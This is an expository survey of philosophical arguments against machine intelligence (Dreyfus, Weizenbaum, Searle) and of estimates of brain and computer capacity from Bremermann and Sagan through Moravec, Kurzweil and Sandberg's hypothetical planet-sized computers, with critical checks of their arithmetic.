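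In later work Dreyfus called this everyday ability skilled coping, which means acting well without consulting rules, as an experienced driver does in traffic. More memory cannot replace it and may make things worse, since a computer with ten times as many stored facts must exclude ten times as many irrelevant ones. He also objected to treating everyday understanding as a harder version of logic. Children understand speech long before they can do geometry, so a scale running from simple calculation up to common sense ranks the two in the wrong order.

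Dreyfus mixes predictions with claims of principle, and the two have fared differently. He predicted that further significant progress was "extremely unlikely" and that the limit was near, and he counted the lack of a computer chess champion as evidence. But he considered it an empirical question how far search methods could go in chess, because chess has exact rules and is in principle fully calculable. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining up to 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus had thought that strong play would need something like a master's ability to see which areas of the board are promising. Deep Blue mostly used more computing, so for chess the capability claim was right and his prediction was wrong.

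Dreyfus argued that a digital computer could not, in principle, reproduce adult behaviour in activities without exact rules, such as understanding ordinary language, by handling separate facts. In one passage, though, he calls the human way of being in a situation "unprogrammable in principle using presently conceivable techniques", which ties the claim partly to the techniques conceivable in 1972. When Bernard Williams reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books and looked for a proof of impossibility, Dreyfus replied in a letter to the magazine that he had explicitly denied offering one. He had offered a pattern of failures and reasons why they occurred where they did. He also rejected the rival explanation that programs failed because the number of combinations to search grew too fast. If that were the only problem, a better way of pruning the search could soon solve it.

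Seymour Papert, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the main early reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). In it he jokes that the best of Dreyfus's philosophical difficulties is that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. By 1988 an engineer at Bell Laboratories had built a robot arm that played it. In Papert's contents list, "Computers Can't Play Chess" is followed by "Nor Can Dreyfus". A chess program had beaten Dreyfus in 1967. Dreyfus complained in a note that he had only described the state of the art in 1965 and had never ruled out amateur play by computers. That is fair, but his paper compared the field to alchemy, so readers could reasonably take it as a forecast.

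Dreyfus raises a stronger reply against himself in the 1965 paper. The brain obeys physics and chemistry, so if scientists knew the equations, a digital computer with enough memory and time could solve them and reproduce what the brain does, without explicit rules about knives or horses. Dreyfus accepts this in principle but dismisses it in practice, because nobody knows the equations and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take far too long. Neuroscience may remove the first obstacle. The second is a shortage of computing, and a reader who believes in computers a trillion times faster has no reason to accept it. Dreyfus would still say that such a machine was simulating the brain's chemistry, not processing information as people do. But he would have little case left that it could never behave intelligently, unless intelligence requires a body. He mentions that possibility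 in 1965 without defending it, and gives it a chapter in 1972.

In 1988 the Dreyfus brothers distinguished researchers who wrote programs to manipulate symbols from those who simulated networks of neurons that learned from examples. The regress of rules is a problem for symbol programs, but much less clearly for a network whose programmers never write down what a knife is for. The brothers doubted that a network would generalise from its examples as people do. They suggested that, to share human ideas of similarity, it might need the brain's architecture and initial connections as well as its size, and perhaps a human body with human needs. Large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text, now translate and converse fluently, so the 1972 prediction has failed for language too.

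### Weizenbaum on what computers should decide

In 1966, Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a patient's statements into questions. It had almost no knowledge of anything, but people still confided in it. This alarmed Weizenbaum, as did the fact that some psychiatrists thought a more developed version could treat patients.

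Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) leaves open how intelligent computers might become. Just Tech's article of the same name summarises the book's central distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding is a kind of calculation, which a programmer can ultimately write down, while choosing depends on judgement, which also takes in things that are not mathematical, such as emotions. Weizenbaum believed that computers would always lack compassion and wisdom, so people should never let them make important decisions. *The Limits of Computation* quotes his argument that computers had "reinforced and amplified" an older pressure towards a mechanical image of human beings.

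The University of St Andrews' lecture notes on *Computer Power and Human Reason* retell a story from the Vietnam War that shows what Joseph Weizenbaum feared. Some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing but thought moral opposition was not enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines as a technical alternative. This replaced a moral question with a technical one about what could replace the bombing, which a faster computer would have answered sooner without addressing the moral question.

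Weizenbaum's argument needs both a factual premise, that computers lack compassion and wisdom because they do not share human lives, and a moral one, that nobody without these qualities should make grave decisions about people. Neither premise concerns memory or speed. In his view, even a computer that predicted reoffending better than any judge should not sentence people.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had once asked Weizenbaum what judges know that nobody could tell a computer, and expected the answer "nothing". Weizenbaum thought the question missed the point. In a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book, McCarthy wrote that a computer psychotherapist would be moral if it cured people. The objection is serious, because human judges can be tired, prejudiced or cruel, and a defendant who gets a fairer sentence from a machine may not mind that it feels nothing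 for him. A defender of Weizenbaum can answer that someone must be answerable for a sentence, and that a machine nobody can reproach or persuade is not answerable. This supports keeping a responsible person in charge, but not banning the use of the machine's advice.

Weizenbaum's rules about research are harder to defend. Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher of online learning, quotes two of them. Weizenbaum held that scientists should reject projects that ought to disgust any civilised person, such as connecting an animal's brain to a computer, and projects with irreversible side effects that nobody can entirely foresee, such as automatic speech recognition. Downes agrees that science needs moral limits but finds Weizenbaum's basis for them weak. Few people today are disgusted by a phone that takes dictation. Weizenbaum himself accepted that these judgements bound only him.

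He is relevant to the rankings mainly as a critic of the superiority claim. He can accept that each larger computer does more than the last and still deny that it is better at judging what to do.

### Searle's Chinese Room

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* reports that Searle distinguished "weak AI", which treats computers as useful for simulating and studying thought, from "strong AI", which holds that a computer with the right program literally understands. (Writers on Lucas and Penrose use "strong AI" more loosely, for any machine with human cognitive abilities.) Searle attacks only strong AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his method is to imagine doing oneself whatever would create understanding if the theory were true.

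John Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese. The rules identify the characters only by shape and tell him which ones to hand out when certain others come in. Unknown to him, the people outside regard the incoming papers as questions and the outgoing ones as answers. His answers look like those of a native speaker, yet he does not understand a word. Searle argues that he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, so running the program cannot be what creates understanding.

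Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains and Programs*, states the argument in terms of intentionality, the property that thoughts have of being about something. His first premise, which he takes to be an established fact, is that the brain's physical workings produce intentionality. His second, which the Chinese room is supposed to show, is that running a program is never enough by itself to produce it. He concludes that anything that produces intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's, and that nobody will create a mind just by writing programs. He allows that an artificial device with the right physical powers could think, since he regards the brain itself as a kind of machine.

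The best-known answer to Searle's Chinese room argument, the systems reply, is that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, papers and stores of characters. On this view, the whole system understands Chinese, just as a person understands English although no single neuron does. Searle responds that the man could memorise all the rules and data and do the work in his head, outdoors. He would then be the whole system, but he still would not know that one of the squiggles means "hamburger".

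Searle's critics are not satisfied. A man who had memorised the program would answer questions in Chinese about history, jokes and his own supposed childhood, but could not translate a word of his answers into English. It would be natural to say that one body had two sets of abilities, and that the English speaker was in no position to report on the Chinese one. Searle finds this absurd, but his evidence is that the man notices no understanding, which is good evidence only if any understanding there would have to be the man's.

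Searle held that enlarging the Chinese room would add no understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes a summary in which the boxes of characters are the database and the instruction book is the program. More boxes would give the man inside more symbols to store, and a longer book would give him more rules about their shapes. If he worked a billion times faster, he would produce his answers sooner but understand them no better. In 1990 Searle replaced the man with a gymnasium full of people who knew no Chinese and passed symbols to each other like neurons in a network, and he thought this added no understanding either.

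Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers who work closely with neuroscience, replied in *Scientific American* the same year with a thought experiment. In the nineteenth century the physicist James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A sceptic could have tested this by waving a magnet in a dark room. Moving a magnet produces such waves, but the room stays dark, so the sceptic would conclude that light must be something else. The sceptic would be wrong, because waves from a hand-waved magnet oscillate only a few times a second, while red light oscillates about 450 trillion times a second. The magnet's waves would be visible if they oscillated about a hundred trillion times faster.

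The Churchlands argued that nobody can tell from a slow and tiny version of a process what the process cannot become. They did not claim that speeding up Searle's room would make it understand. They doubted that a program like the one he describes, working through its rules one at a time, would produce a mind, and expected more from networks built like the brain. Searle replied that physics explains how oscillation produces light, whereas symbols have no physical effects by virtue of being symbols, so there is nothing for extra speed to amplify. His reply depends on setting aside the computer that handles the symbols, which does have physical effects, and the dispute is over whether those effects are the right ones to produce a mind.

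The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that Searle makes the program seem far simpler than it would have to be. Readers picture a man with a few baskets and a book, but a program that could hold any conversation would need an enormous amount of knowledge about the world, itself and the person asking. Dennett also argued that speed is part of intelligence, because a mind has to deal with events as they happen. If one answer took 10^15 steps, a man doing one step a second without sleeping would need about 32 million years to produce it. It is hard to have reliable intuitions about what such a system would understand.

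Dennett's point weakens the thought experiment but does not show that the fast system understands. Speed affects whether a system can hold a conversation, but Searle had already granted that his room converses perfectly. If understanding means more than performance, no performance can prove it, and a critic can deny it to a system that never fails. By the same standard, no one could prove that other people understand anything. Searle answers that everyone takes other minds for granted, as physicists take objects for granted.

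The Chinese Room argument therefore does not challenge Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which concerns performance. If Searle is right, the computers in the rankings could greatly exceed people in every domain of interest and still not be minds. Size would not indicate which things are minds, and a small piece of the right material could understand more than a computer the size of a star.

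| Argument | What the computer supposedly lacks | Does scale matter? | Could a test settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas | The ability to see that its own Gödel formula is true | No, because every larger machine has a formula of its own | No, since the dispute is about whether people can know that they are consistent |
| Penrose | Mathematical insight that no computation can reproduce | Not for computers; the physics of the device matters | In part, by looking in the brain for a process that no computer can simulate |
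| Dreyfus | A sense of what is relevant, which comes from having a body, needs and skills | More stored facts do not help a program of explicit rules, but enough computing might simulate a brain | Yes for his predictions, several of which have failed; only in part for his claims of principle |
| Weizenbaum | Compassion, wisdom and judgement | No, since a more capable machine still should not make the choice | No, because the argument is about what people ought to allow |
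| Searle | Understanding of what its symbols mean | No; the Churchlands and Dennett reply that speed and complexity can matter | Not by behaviour, since the room already answers like a native speaker |

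## Numerical scales for brains and computers, 1962–1999

Dreyfus thought that a computer would take far too long to simulate the brain's chemistry, but he did not say how much computing a brain does. Between 1962 and 1999 a few scientists, engineers and futurists tried to estimate this, as well as the most computing that any object could do. Their numbers made it possible to place a fly, a person and a supercomputer on one scale. Their estimates for the human brain ranged from about 10^12 to 2 × 10^16 operations per second, mainly because they counted different things.

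### The most that matter could compute

In 1962 Hans Bremermann, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, conjectured that no system, living or artificial, can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second for each gram of its mass. He combined Einstein's equation E = mc², which sets the total energy available to a machine of mass m, with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Under that principle, the machine cannot distinguish two energy levels in a time t if they differ by less than about h/t, where h is Planck's constant.

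Suppose the machine stores each bit as the presence or absence of a packet of energy, and reads every bit once per interval t. Each packet must hold at least h/t, or the machine could not detect it. The machine can therefore hold at most mc²t/h packets, and reading that many bits in a time t gives a rate of mc²/h. The rate does not depend on t, because shorter intervals allow more readings but require bigger packets. For one gram the formula gives about 1.4 × 10^47 bits per second, which Bremermann rounded up.

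The bound is generous because it assumes that all the machine's mass becomes energy that carries data. One gram of matter contains about as much energy as the Nagasaki bomb released. The physicist Seth Lloyd later reworked the limit for a one-kilogram computer.

Bremermann used his limit to argue against relying on size. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at the limit for ten billion years, would process about 4 × 10^92 bits. Chess has something like 10^120 possible sequences of moves, so even that computer could not examine them all. He concluded that people would need better methods to solve such problems, because no amount of computing would be enough. Futurists have mostly cited his limit without mentioning this argument.

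### Counting what a civilisation knows

In *The Cosmic Connection* (1973), Sagan estimated the total of human knowledge so that he could place humanity on his lettered scale of the information a civilisation holds. English has about 32 letters and punctuation marks, so each takes five bits and a word takes twenty to thirty. A book of 100,000 words holds about three million bits, and the ten million volumes of the largest libraries hold about 3 × 10^13. After allowing for pictures, oral tradition and inherited knowledge, he settled on 10^14 or 10^15 bits for humanity and called this Type H. His scale starts at a million bits for A and rises tenfold with each letter, so 10^14 should have been I.

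The bottom of the scale has a bigger problem, because Sagan counted things there, while for the libraries he counted bits. He illustrates Type A with the game of Twenty Questions, in which three preliminary answers (such as whether the thing is alive) and twenty more divide the universe into 2^23, or about ten million, "pieces or bits". But 23 yes-or-no answers are 23 bits, and ten million is the number of things those answers can tell apart. The figure may still be reasonable, since a society that can tell ten million things apart must store something about each of them.

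Sagan's own examples also show that a count of bits reveals little about importance. He quotes the physicist Philip Morrison's estimate that all the writing that survives from classical Greece comes to about 10^9 bits, and a few lines later gives the same figure for one large, high-quality colour photograph. Sagan was aware of this, and wanted to show that a short radio message from another civilisation could change a society profoundly.

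At the other end of the scale, Type Z would be a billion galaxies, each with a million inhabited worlds, pooling all their information. Sagan thought that the universe was too young to contain one, and called a universal intelligence "a kind of god that cannot exist". He thought that even neighbouring galaxies would need about a hundred exchanges to form a common culture, which would take about a billion years because signals cannot travel faster than light. The most distant galaxies have had time for one exchange at most.

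### The sentience quotient

Robert Freitas, a writer on extraterrestrial life, wanted one number for any thinking thing, whether plant, person or alien. Freitas (1984), in *Xenopsychology*, an article for the science-fiction magazine *Analog*, defined the sentience quotient as

SQ = log₁₀(I / M)

where I is the number of bits a brain processes per second and M is its mass in kilograms. He put the mass of a human neuron at about 10^-10 kilograms and its processing rate at 1,000 to 3,000 bits per second. Taking the lower rate, I/M is 1,000 divided by 10^-10, or 10^13, and its logarithm is 13. A brain of ten billion such neurons processes ten billion times as many bits and has ten billion times the mass, so it also scores 13.

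| Thinker | Freitas's reasoning | SQ |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest conceivable brain | one neuron with the mass of the universe (10^52 kg), taking the age of the universe (10^18 seconds) to process one bit | −70 |
| Most plants | they take hours to respond to anything | −2 |
| Venus flytrap | about one bit per second in 10 to 100 grams | +1 |
| Apple II home computer | not shown | +5 |
| Cray-1 supercomputer | not shown | +9 |
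| Human | 1,000 to 3,000 bits per second in a neuron of 10^-10 kg | +13 |
| Computer made of superconducting switches | 10^11 bits per second in a switch of 10^-12 kg | +23 |
| Best conceivable brain | Bremermann's limit | +50 |

Because the sentience quotient divides by mass, it ranks minds by how densely they process information, not by their size. A Cray-1 weighed about five tonnes and produced perhaps 10^10 bits of results per second, some three thousand times as many as an Apple II, which weighed about five kilograms. Using the weight of the whole machine gives both a score of roughly +6. (Freitas must have counted differently to get +5 and +9.) A futurist therefore cannot use the quotient to show that a planet-sized computer outranks a small one.

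Freitas divided by mass because signals have shorter distances to cross in a lighter brain, and it has less trouble getting rid of heat. He also noted that animals from insects to mammals score within several points of humans, and that a poorly programmed or very small brain with a high quotient "could still be very stupid". This caveat should have ruled out using the quotient to rank minds, but he went on to do so. He suggested that no message could mean much across a gap of ten points or more, and wondered what a being at +50 could have to say to us. Yet people have little to say to a honeybee, which is only a few points from a human.

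His earlier manuscript, *Xenology* (1979), divides the scale into levels ten points apart, each with a new kind of awareness: reactivity at 0, consciousness at 10, then "communality", "hypersociality", "galacticity" and, at 50, "universality". Freitas calls this a purely speculative hypothesis. Under it, a speck of 10^-12 kilograms with an SQ of 20 would rank one level above humans. It would process a hundred million bits per second, one hundred-thousandth of the rate he gave for the human brain in 1984.

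Freitas gave humans a score of 10 in 1979, using the mass of the whole body, about 100 kilograms, and assuming that the brain's connections were highly redundant. Five years later he used the mass of a neuron instead and dropped the redundancy assumption, which raised the human score by three points, or a factor of a thousand.

In late 1999 *Sentience Quotient*, a post to the futurist mailing list Extropians, recommended Freitas's measure as a first step towards deciding which things have feelings. The measure's name may have encouraged this use, but its formula contains only an information-processing rate and a mass. Searle would have objected that making his Chinese room denser would not make it understand any more.

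### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, needed a way to compare brains with the computers in his robots. In *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated the brain at about 10^13 calculations per second. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) raised this estimate tenfold. Moravec measured computers in millions of instructions per second (MIPS) and started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand the retina unusually well, and its function is similar to that of robot vision programs.

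1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, so the retina makes a million detections per image.
2. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for one such detection, or 100 million instructions for a million of them.
3. The retina handles about ten images per second, which makes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
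4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.
5. Matching the brain's overall behaviour should therefore take about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec estimated memory separately. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the junctions between neurons) stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for each MIPS. Ordinary computers have roughly the same ratio. He then plotted animals and machines on a chart of speed against memory, where a 100-MIPS robot van was level with a housefly. The chart shows the computer needed to imitate each animal, which can be very different from the computing the animal could do on request. People doing sums, for example, manage less than a millionth of a MIPS.

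Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine one position, so it would have to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue's 200 million positions per second. That is a thirtieth of his estimate. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to such a strange task, and concluded that the near-equal match between Kasparov and Deep Blue supported the estimate.

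The check is weak, because nobody has measured what share of Kasparov's brainpower went into chess. If the brain were equivalent to 10 billion MIPS, the share would be one part in three thousand, which seems just as plausible. The figure of 16,000 instructions also depends on how well people program. In 2009 a program called Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires at grandmaster level while running on a mobile phone. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions per second, ten thousand times fewer than Deep Blue. If Moravec had based his calculation on the phone, the same reasoning would have made his estimate of the brain's computing power ten thousand times smaller.

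In the fourth step, Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, but a human retina covers about eleven square centimetres. With that area and his thickness, the brain is only about 3,000 times as large as the retina, and the estimate falls to about 3 million MIPS. Deep Blue would then have matched the whole of Kasparov's brain rather than a thirtieth of it.

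The journal printed comments from other researchers with the paper. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neural-network researcher, pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He wrote that this would make Moravec's figure too small, but multiplying by a smaller number would give a lower estimate, which would make Moravec's figure too large. Sandberg also estimated the brain's computing power at 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure, by counting each signal between groups of neurons as one instruction. Moravec replied that volume was a better guide than neuron counts, since evolution can as easily make two small neurons as one twice the size. He thought the final result of a computation mattered, not "the fuss in doing it".

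This principle is reasonable, but it makes the estimate depend on the programs used for comparison. If someone wrote a vision program that needed only ten instructions per detection, the estimate for the brain would fall tenfold. The method also assumes that the rest of the brain's work is like the retina's. Nobody had a program for planning a journey or understanding a joke that could provide a second comparison.

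Moravec's method gives a sperm whale, whose brain weighs about eight kilograms, roughly 500 million MIPS, five times the human figure. A defender of the method can reply that the whale uses the extra tissue to run a very large body, or that its brain has a different structure, but both replies imply that size alone does not determine ability.

### Does matching the count bring the ability?

Moravec argued more broadly that progress in AI keeps pace with the speed of the computers available to researchers. He pointed out that AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because researchers had to use cheaper and cheaper machines as computers improved. After 1990 the computing power available to them doubled every year, and machines began to read print, recognise speech and drive across the country. He compared computing power to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities. It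 had covered arithmetic and rote memory, had reached chess and theorem proving, and would one day cover the peaks of hand-eye coordination and social interaction.

The economist Robin Hanson replied that chess, speech and handwriting recognition were poor evidence. Many AI researchers, he argued, had avoided these fields because they saw that the fields lacked computing power, and had chosen ones where they thought programs lacked knowledge. Faster hardware would not necessarily help there. Moravec answered that those researchers had tried to skim off "the conscious surface of human thought", while most human skill is unconscious and needs both enormous speed and enormous stores of knowledge. His answer supports the importance of speed, but it also implies that someone has to acquire the knowledge.

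Hanson also asked whether, on Moravec's theory, a funder should fire most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec worked through an example with invented numbers. A thousand researchers with ordinary computers would reach human-level AI in year 20, when the hardware became fast enough. If the funder fired seven-eighths of them and let the others share the money, the hardware would be ready in year 17, and with only ten left, in year 14. But Moravec thought that turning fast hardware into an able machine also took a great many experiments, and he did not believe ten people could run enough of them in that time.

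Włodzisław Duch, a Polish researcher on computational intelligence, objected that a machine needed the right structure as well as speed. He recalled that Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s had advertised its machines by their logical inferences per second but had achieved little. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. Its brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, while he thought the computers used in AI research had been a hundred million times too weak. His answer supports the claim that too little computing power prevents intelligence, but it does not show that enough computing power produces it.

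### Merkle's energy estimate

Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who had helped to invent public-key cryptography, estimated a limit on the brain's computing power from its energy use in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989). He started from the brain's consumption of about 25 watts and assumed that about 10 watts go into computing. Many nerve fibres have an insulating sheath with gaps about a millimetre apart, and a nerve impulse jumps from gap to gap. Each jump discharges a stretch of membrane that behaves like a small capacitor, with a capacitance C of about 9 × 10^-13 farads and a voltage V of 0.11 volts across it. The stored energy is ½CV², about 5 × 10^-15 joules, so 10 watts can power about 2 × 10^15 jumps per second.

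He then converted jumps into synapse operations, which are closer to computations. A person recognises an image in about a tenth of a second. Each synapse takes about a thousandth of a second, so the signal can pass through at most a hundred synapses. Merkle supposed that it travels about a hundred millimetres in that time, which makes one synapse per millimetre, or one synapse operation per jump.

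Merkle compared the result with two other methods. Multiplying 10^15 synapses by ten impulses per second gives 10^16 operations per second. A retina calculation like Moravec's, but with a hundred images per second where Moravec later assumed ten, gives 10^12 to 10^14. Merkle concluded that the brain's raw power lies between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second.

The energy method has the advantage that its upper limit does not depend on any vision program. At 5 × 10^-15 joules, one jump uses nearly two million times the Landauer limit, so physics would allow a brain that uses far less energy. But the upper limit applies to impulses, and an impulse may contribute a great deal to a thought or nothing. Merkle acknowledged the difference, and thought the retina figures were lower because an addition is a more powerful operation than a signal crossing a synapse.

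He was less careful with future computers. He expected molecular engineering to produce a desktop computer capable of 10^25 gate operations per second, which, with the right software, would have the abilities of a billion to a trillion people. These numbers come from dividing 10^25 by 10^16 and by 10^13. A gate operation is an elementary step in a circuit, and even one addition of two long numbers takes hundreds of them. If a synapse does about as much work as an addition, his estimates for the desktop computer are at least 100 times too high.

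### Kurzweil's thousand dollars

The inventor Ray Kurzweil added price to the comparison in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy in each year from 1900. He then extended the curve through the twenty-first century and marked where it would match an insect's brain, a mouse's brain, a human brain and all human brains together. He estimated the human brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2020.

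The extension depended on accelerating growth. According to Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, which presents the same trend, computer speed per unit of cost had doubled every three years until 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the end of the century. Kurzweil later revised his estimate of the brain's speed to 10^16 calculations per second. In the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one human brain in about 2023 and of ten billion in about 2049. That increase requires 33 doublings in 26 years, or one every nine or ten months. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch found in 2022 that the speed per dollar of the graphics processors now used for AI had been doubling about every two and a half years. At that rate, the same increase would take more than eighty years.

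Kurzweil's ladder multiplies the figure for one human brain by ten billion to represent all humans. But ten billion people know different things, do different jobs and disagree. A computer with 10^26 operations per second could run one program very fast or many programs side by side, and its price does not determine which of these, if either, would equal the human race.

### When the hardware arrived

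In 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L became the first supercomputer to pass Moravec's 10^14 instructions per second on the standard benchmark, if a floating-point operation (one arithmetic step, such as an addition) counts as an instruction. This was earlier than Moravec had expected. In October that year, five driverless vehicles finished a 212-kilometre desert course, while the best entrant a year before had covered less than twelve kilometres. But computers were still so bad at telling cats from dogs in photographs that in 2007 Microsoft researchers proposed keeping automated programs off websites by asking visitors to pick out the cats.

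Moravec had predicted that institutions would not waste such expensive machines on imitating a person, and they used them mostly for physics. IBM's Watson is a better test. In 2011 it beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* on hardware capable of about 80 trillion operations per second, close to Moravec's figure for a whole human brain. Yet it could do little except answer quiz questions.

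Moravec also predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS (10^14 instructions per second) before 2030. In January 2025 Nvidia released a $1,999 graphics card that performs just over 10^14 ordinary floating-point operations per second, so he was right by that count. A $999 card from the same series performs about 5.6 × 10^13, nearly two hundred times fewer than Kurzweil's 10^16. Nvidia also advertises 1.8 × 10^15 operations per second for the cheaper card, a figure that relies on very low-precision numbers and on skipping some of the zeros. Depending on the count used, that card therefore has either about half or eighteen times the computing speed that Moravec estimated for the brain. Either card can run a language model that converses and writes computer programs, which no program could do in 2005 on hardware of similar speed.

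Later estimates for the brain have not converged. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate a brain at different levels of detail: about 10^18 operations per second for the firing of individual neurons, 10^22 for the electrical behaviour of their parts, and 10^43 for the random motion of single molecules. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked instead how much computing power would be enough to match the brain's performance on its tasks. He thought 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21. He added that the right software might be very hard to create.

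All these figures describe a brain or computer in operation and leave out its earlier learning. Moravec had noticed that this matters more for machines than for animals, because every copy of a trained program starts with everything the original learned. He imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times more powerful than any computer that would fit in a robot, working through large sets of examples and passing on the results to robots with modest processors. AI companies now train language models in much this way, and a ranking by operations per second would rate two identical home computers equally even if only one of them had such a model installed.

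## Planet-sized and star-sized computers, from 1995

Moravec and Kurzweil wanted to know when an ordinary buyer could afford a computer equal to a brain. In the same years, subscribers to the Extropians mailing list asked how powerful a computer could become if its builders could use a whole planet or star. At first they joked and speculated, but by 1999 they were giving masses, temperatures and signal delays, so readers can check their calculations.

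*A double feature on the extropians*, a forum post, describes the Extropians as techno-optimist libertarians active online in the 1990s, and lists Bostrom, Hanson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler among the prominent members. Two graduate students started the group's Extropy Institute with no money, one of them recalls in the Roots of Progress newsletter. He adds that the novelist Charles Stross credited the group's mailing list with many of the ideas in *Accelerando*. In *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, McClellan (1995) called the Extropians a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" and talked to a young man about the body he wanted to inhabit after "uploading" his consciousness.

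Uploading, or copying a mind into software, explains much of the list's interest in large computers. An adult's brain stays about the same size for life, but an uploaded mind could expand whenever its owner bought more hardware.

The phrase "Jupiter brain" came out of this group, though its members disagreed about who coined it. Sandberg (1999), in *Re: Meme trace*, traced the idea to Keith Henson, who had talked of converting the mass of Jupiter into computers to run versions of himself. A reply in the same thread noted that Henson claimed no ownership, and suggested that Perry Metzger had coined the term on the list while it was still private. Yudkowsky (1999), in *TECH: Fractal Tardis Brains*, proposed folding several Jupiter brains into pockets of space to make a "meta-Jupiter brain", and saw no reason not to fold up several of those too, if physics permitted.

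### Sandberg's four limits

Anders Sandberg, who had questioned Moravec's estimate of the brain, reasoned from physics instead of this stacking. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999), he assumes that everything intelligent beings do, including art and emotion, can count as information processing. He expects competition for resources to make civilisations process more and more information until they reach physical limits, and he identifies four: density, speed, delay and energy.

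Density is the amount of memory and machinery that fits into a given space. Drexler estimates that molecular memory would need about ten atoms per bit, which would let a cubic centimetre hold 5 × 10^21 bits, about as much as six hundred million one-terabyte drives. Matter as dense as a white dwarf star might hold 10^29 bits in the same volume. Sandberg gives an upper bound of 10^40 bits for matter as dense as the inside of a neutron star, but nobody knows whether such matter can form the stable structures that memory needs.

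Speed depends on the energy of each computing step. Sandberg opens this discussion with Landauer's quip that anyone can scribble a formula linking energy and time on a napkin, but the "trouble begins when people publish their napkins". Above about 10^15 steps per second, the energy involved exceeds the strength of chemical bonds, and a molecular computer starts to break up. A computer using nuclear reactions could take a step in about 4 × 10^-24 seconds.

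Delay grows with size. Sandberg measures it with a delay ratio:

S = L / (v × t)

Here L is the length of the system, v is its signal speed, t is the time of one computing step, and S is the number of steps one part could complete while waiting for a signal from the far side. In a human brain, a signal travelling at 100 metres per second crosses 0.1 metres in a thousandth of a second, about as long as a neuron takes to act, so S is about 1. A microprocessor of 1999 had an S of 0.01 or less. Sandberg puts the internet at about 3, assuming steps of a thousandth of a second. With steps of a billionth of a second, which the internet's computers were then approaching, S would be about three million, because shortening the steps raises S just as enlarging the system does.

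A very large computer has trouble both obtaining energy and getting rid of it as heat. A solid ball produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface, so a larger ball runs hotter, as a subscriber to the list pointed out to Sandberg in 1995. By his formula, a ball that releases P watts per cubic metre and can survive 1,000 kelvin has a radius of at most 170/P kilometres. A human brain releases about 20 watts from 1.4 litres, or 14,000 watts per cubic metre. A solid ball releasing heat at that rate could have a radius of only about 12 metres, unless it pumped its heat to radiators outside.

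A planet-sized computer must therefore avoid most bit erasures, because each one releases at least the amount of heat set by the Landauer limit. It can do this by computing in reversible steps, but error correction is irreversible because it turns several possible faulty states into one correct state. Taking in unpredictable information from outside also produces heat. Sandberg thinks these requirements are modest for a cold machine, which could even operate without outside information.

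Gravity also limits the size of solid machines. If a diamond ball's radius exceeded about 9,760 kilometres, about one and a half times the Earth's, the pressure at its centre would crush its chemical bonds. Jupiter's radius is about 70,000 kilometres, so a Jupiter brain of solid diamond would have to be much smaller than Jupiter. A lighter, more open structure could be larger, but it would have longer signal delays.

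### Zeus, Uranos and Chronos

Sandberg ends with sketches of three computers. One of them, Zeus, is a ball of diamond-like material with nearly twice the Earth's mass. Its processors are grains 0.3 millimetres across. Light crosses a grain in one processing step, a trillionth of a second, so S is 1 within each grain. Every grain has about a hundred links, and about one link in a hundred leads to a distant part of the ball. These long cables take up nearly all the space. A larger ball has more grains and longer cables, so the volume of cable grows as the fourth power of the radius, while the volume of the ball grows only as the third. Sandberg therefore packs the grains into a surface layer about 1,350 metres thick and fills the interior with cable. Zeus runs at 4 kelvin, just above the temperature of empty space, and gives off about 10^10 watts, the output of ten large power stations.

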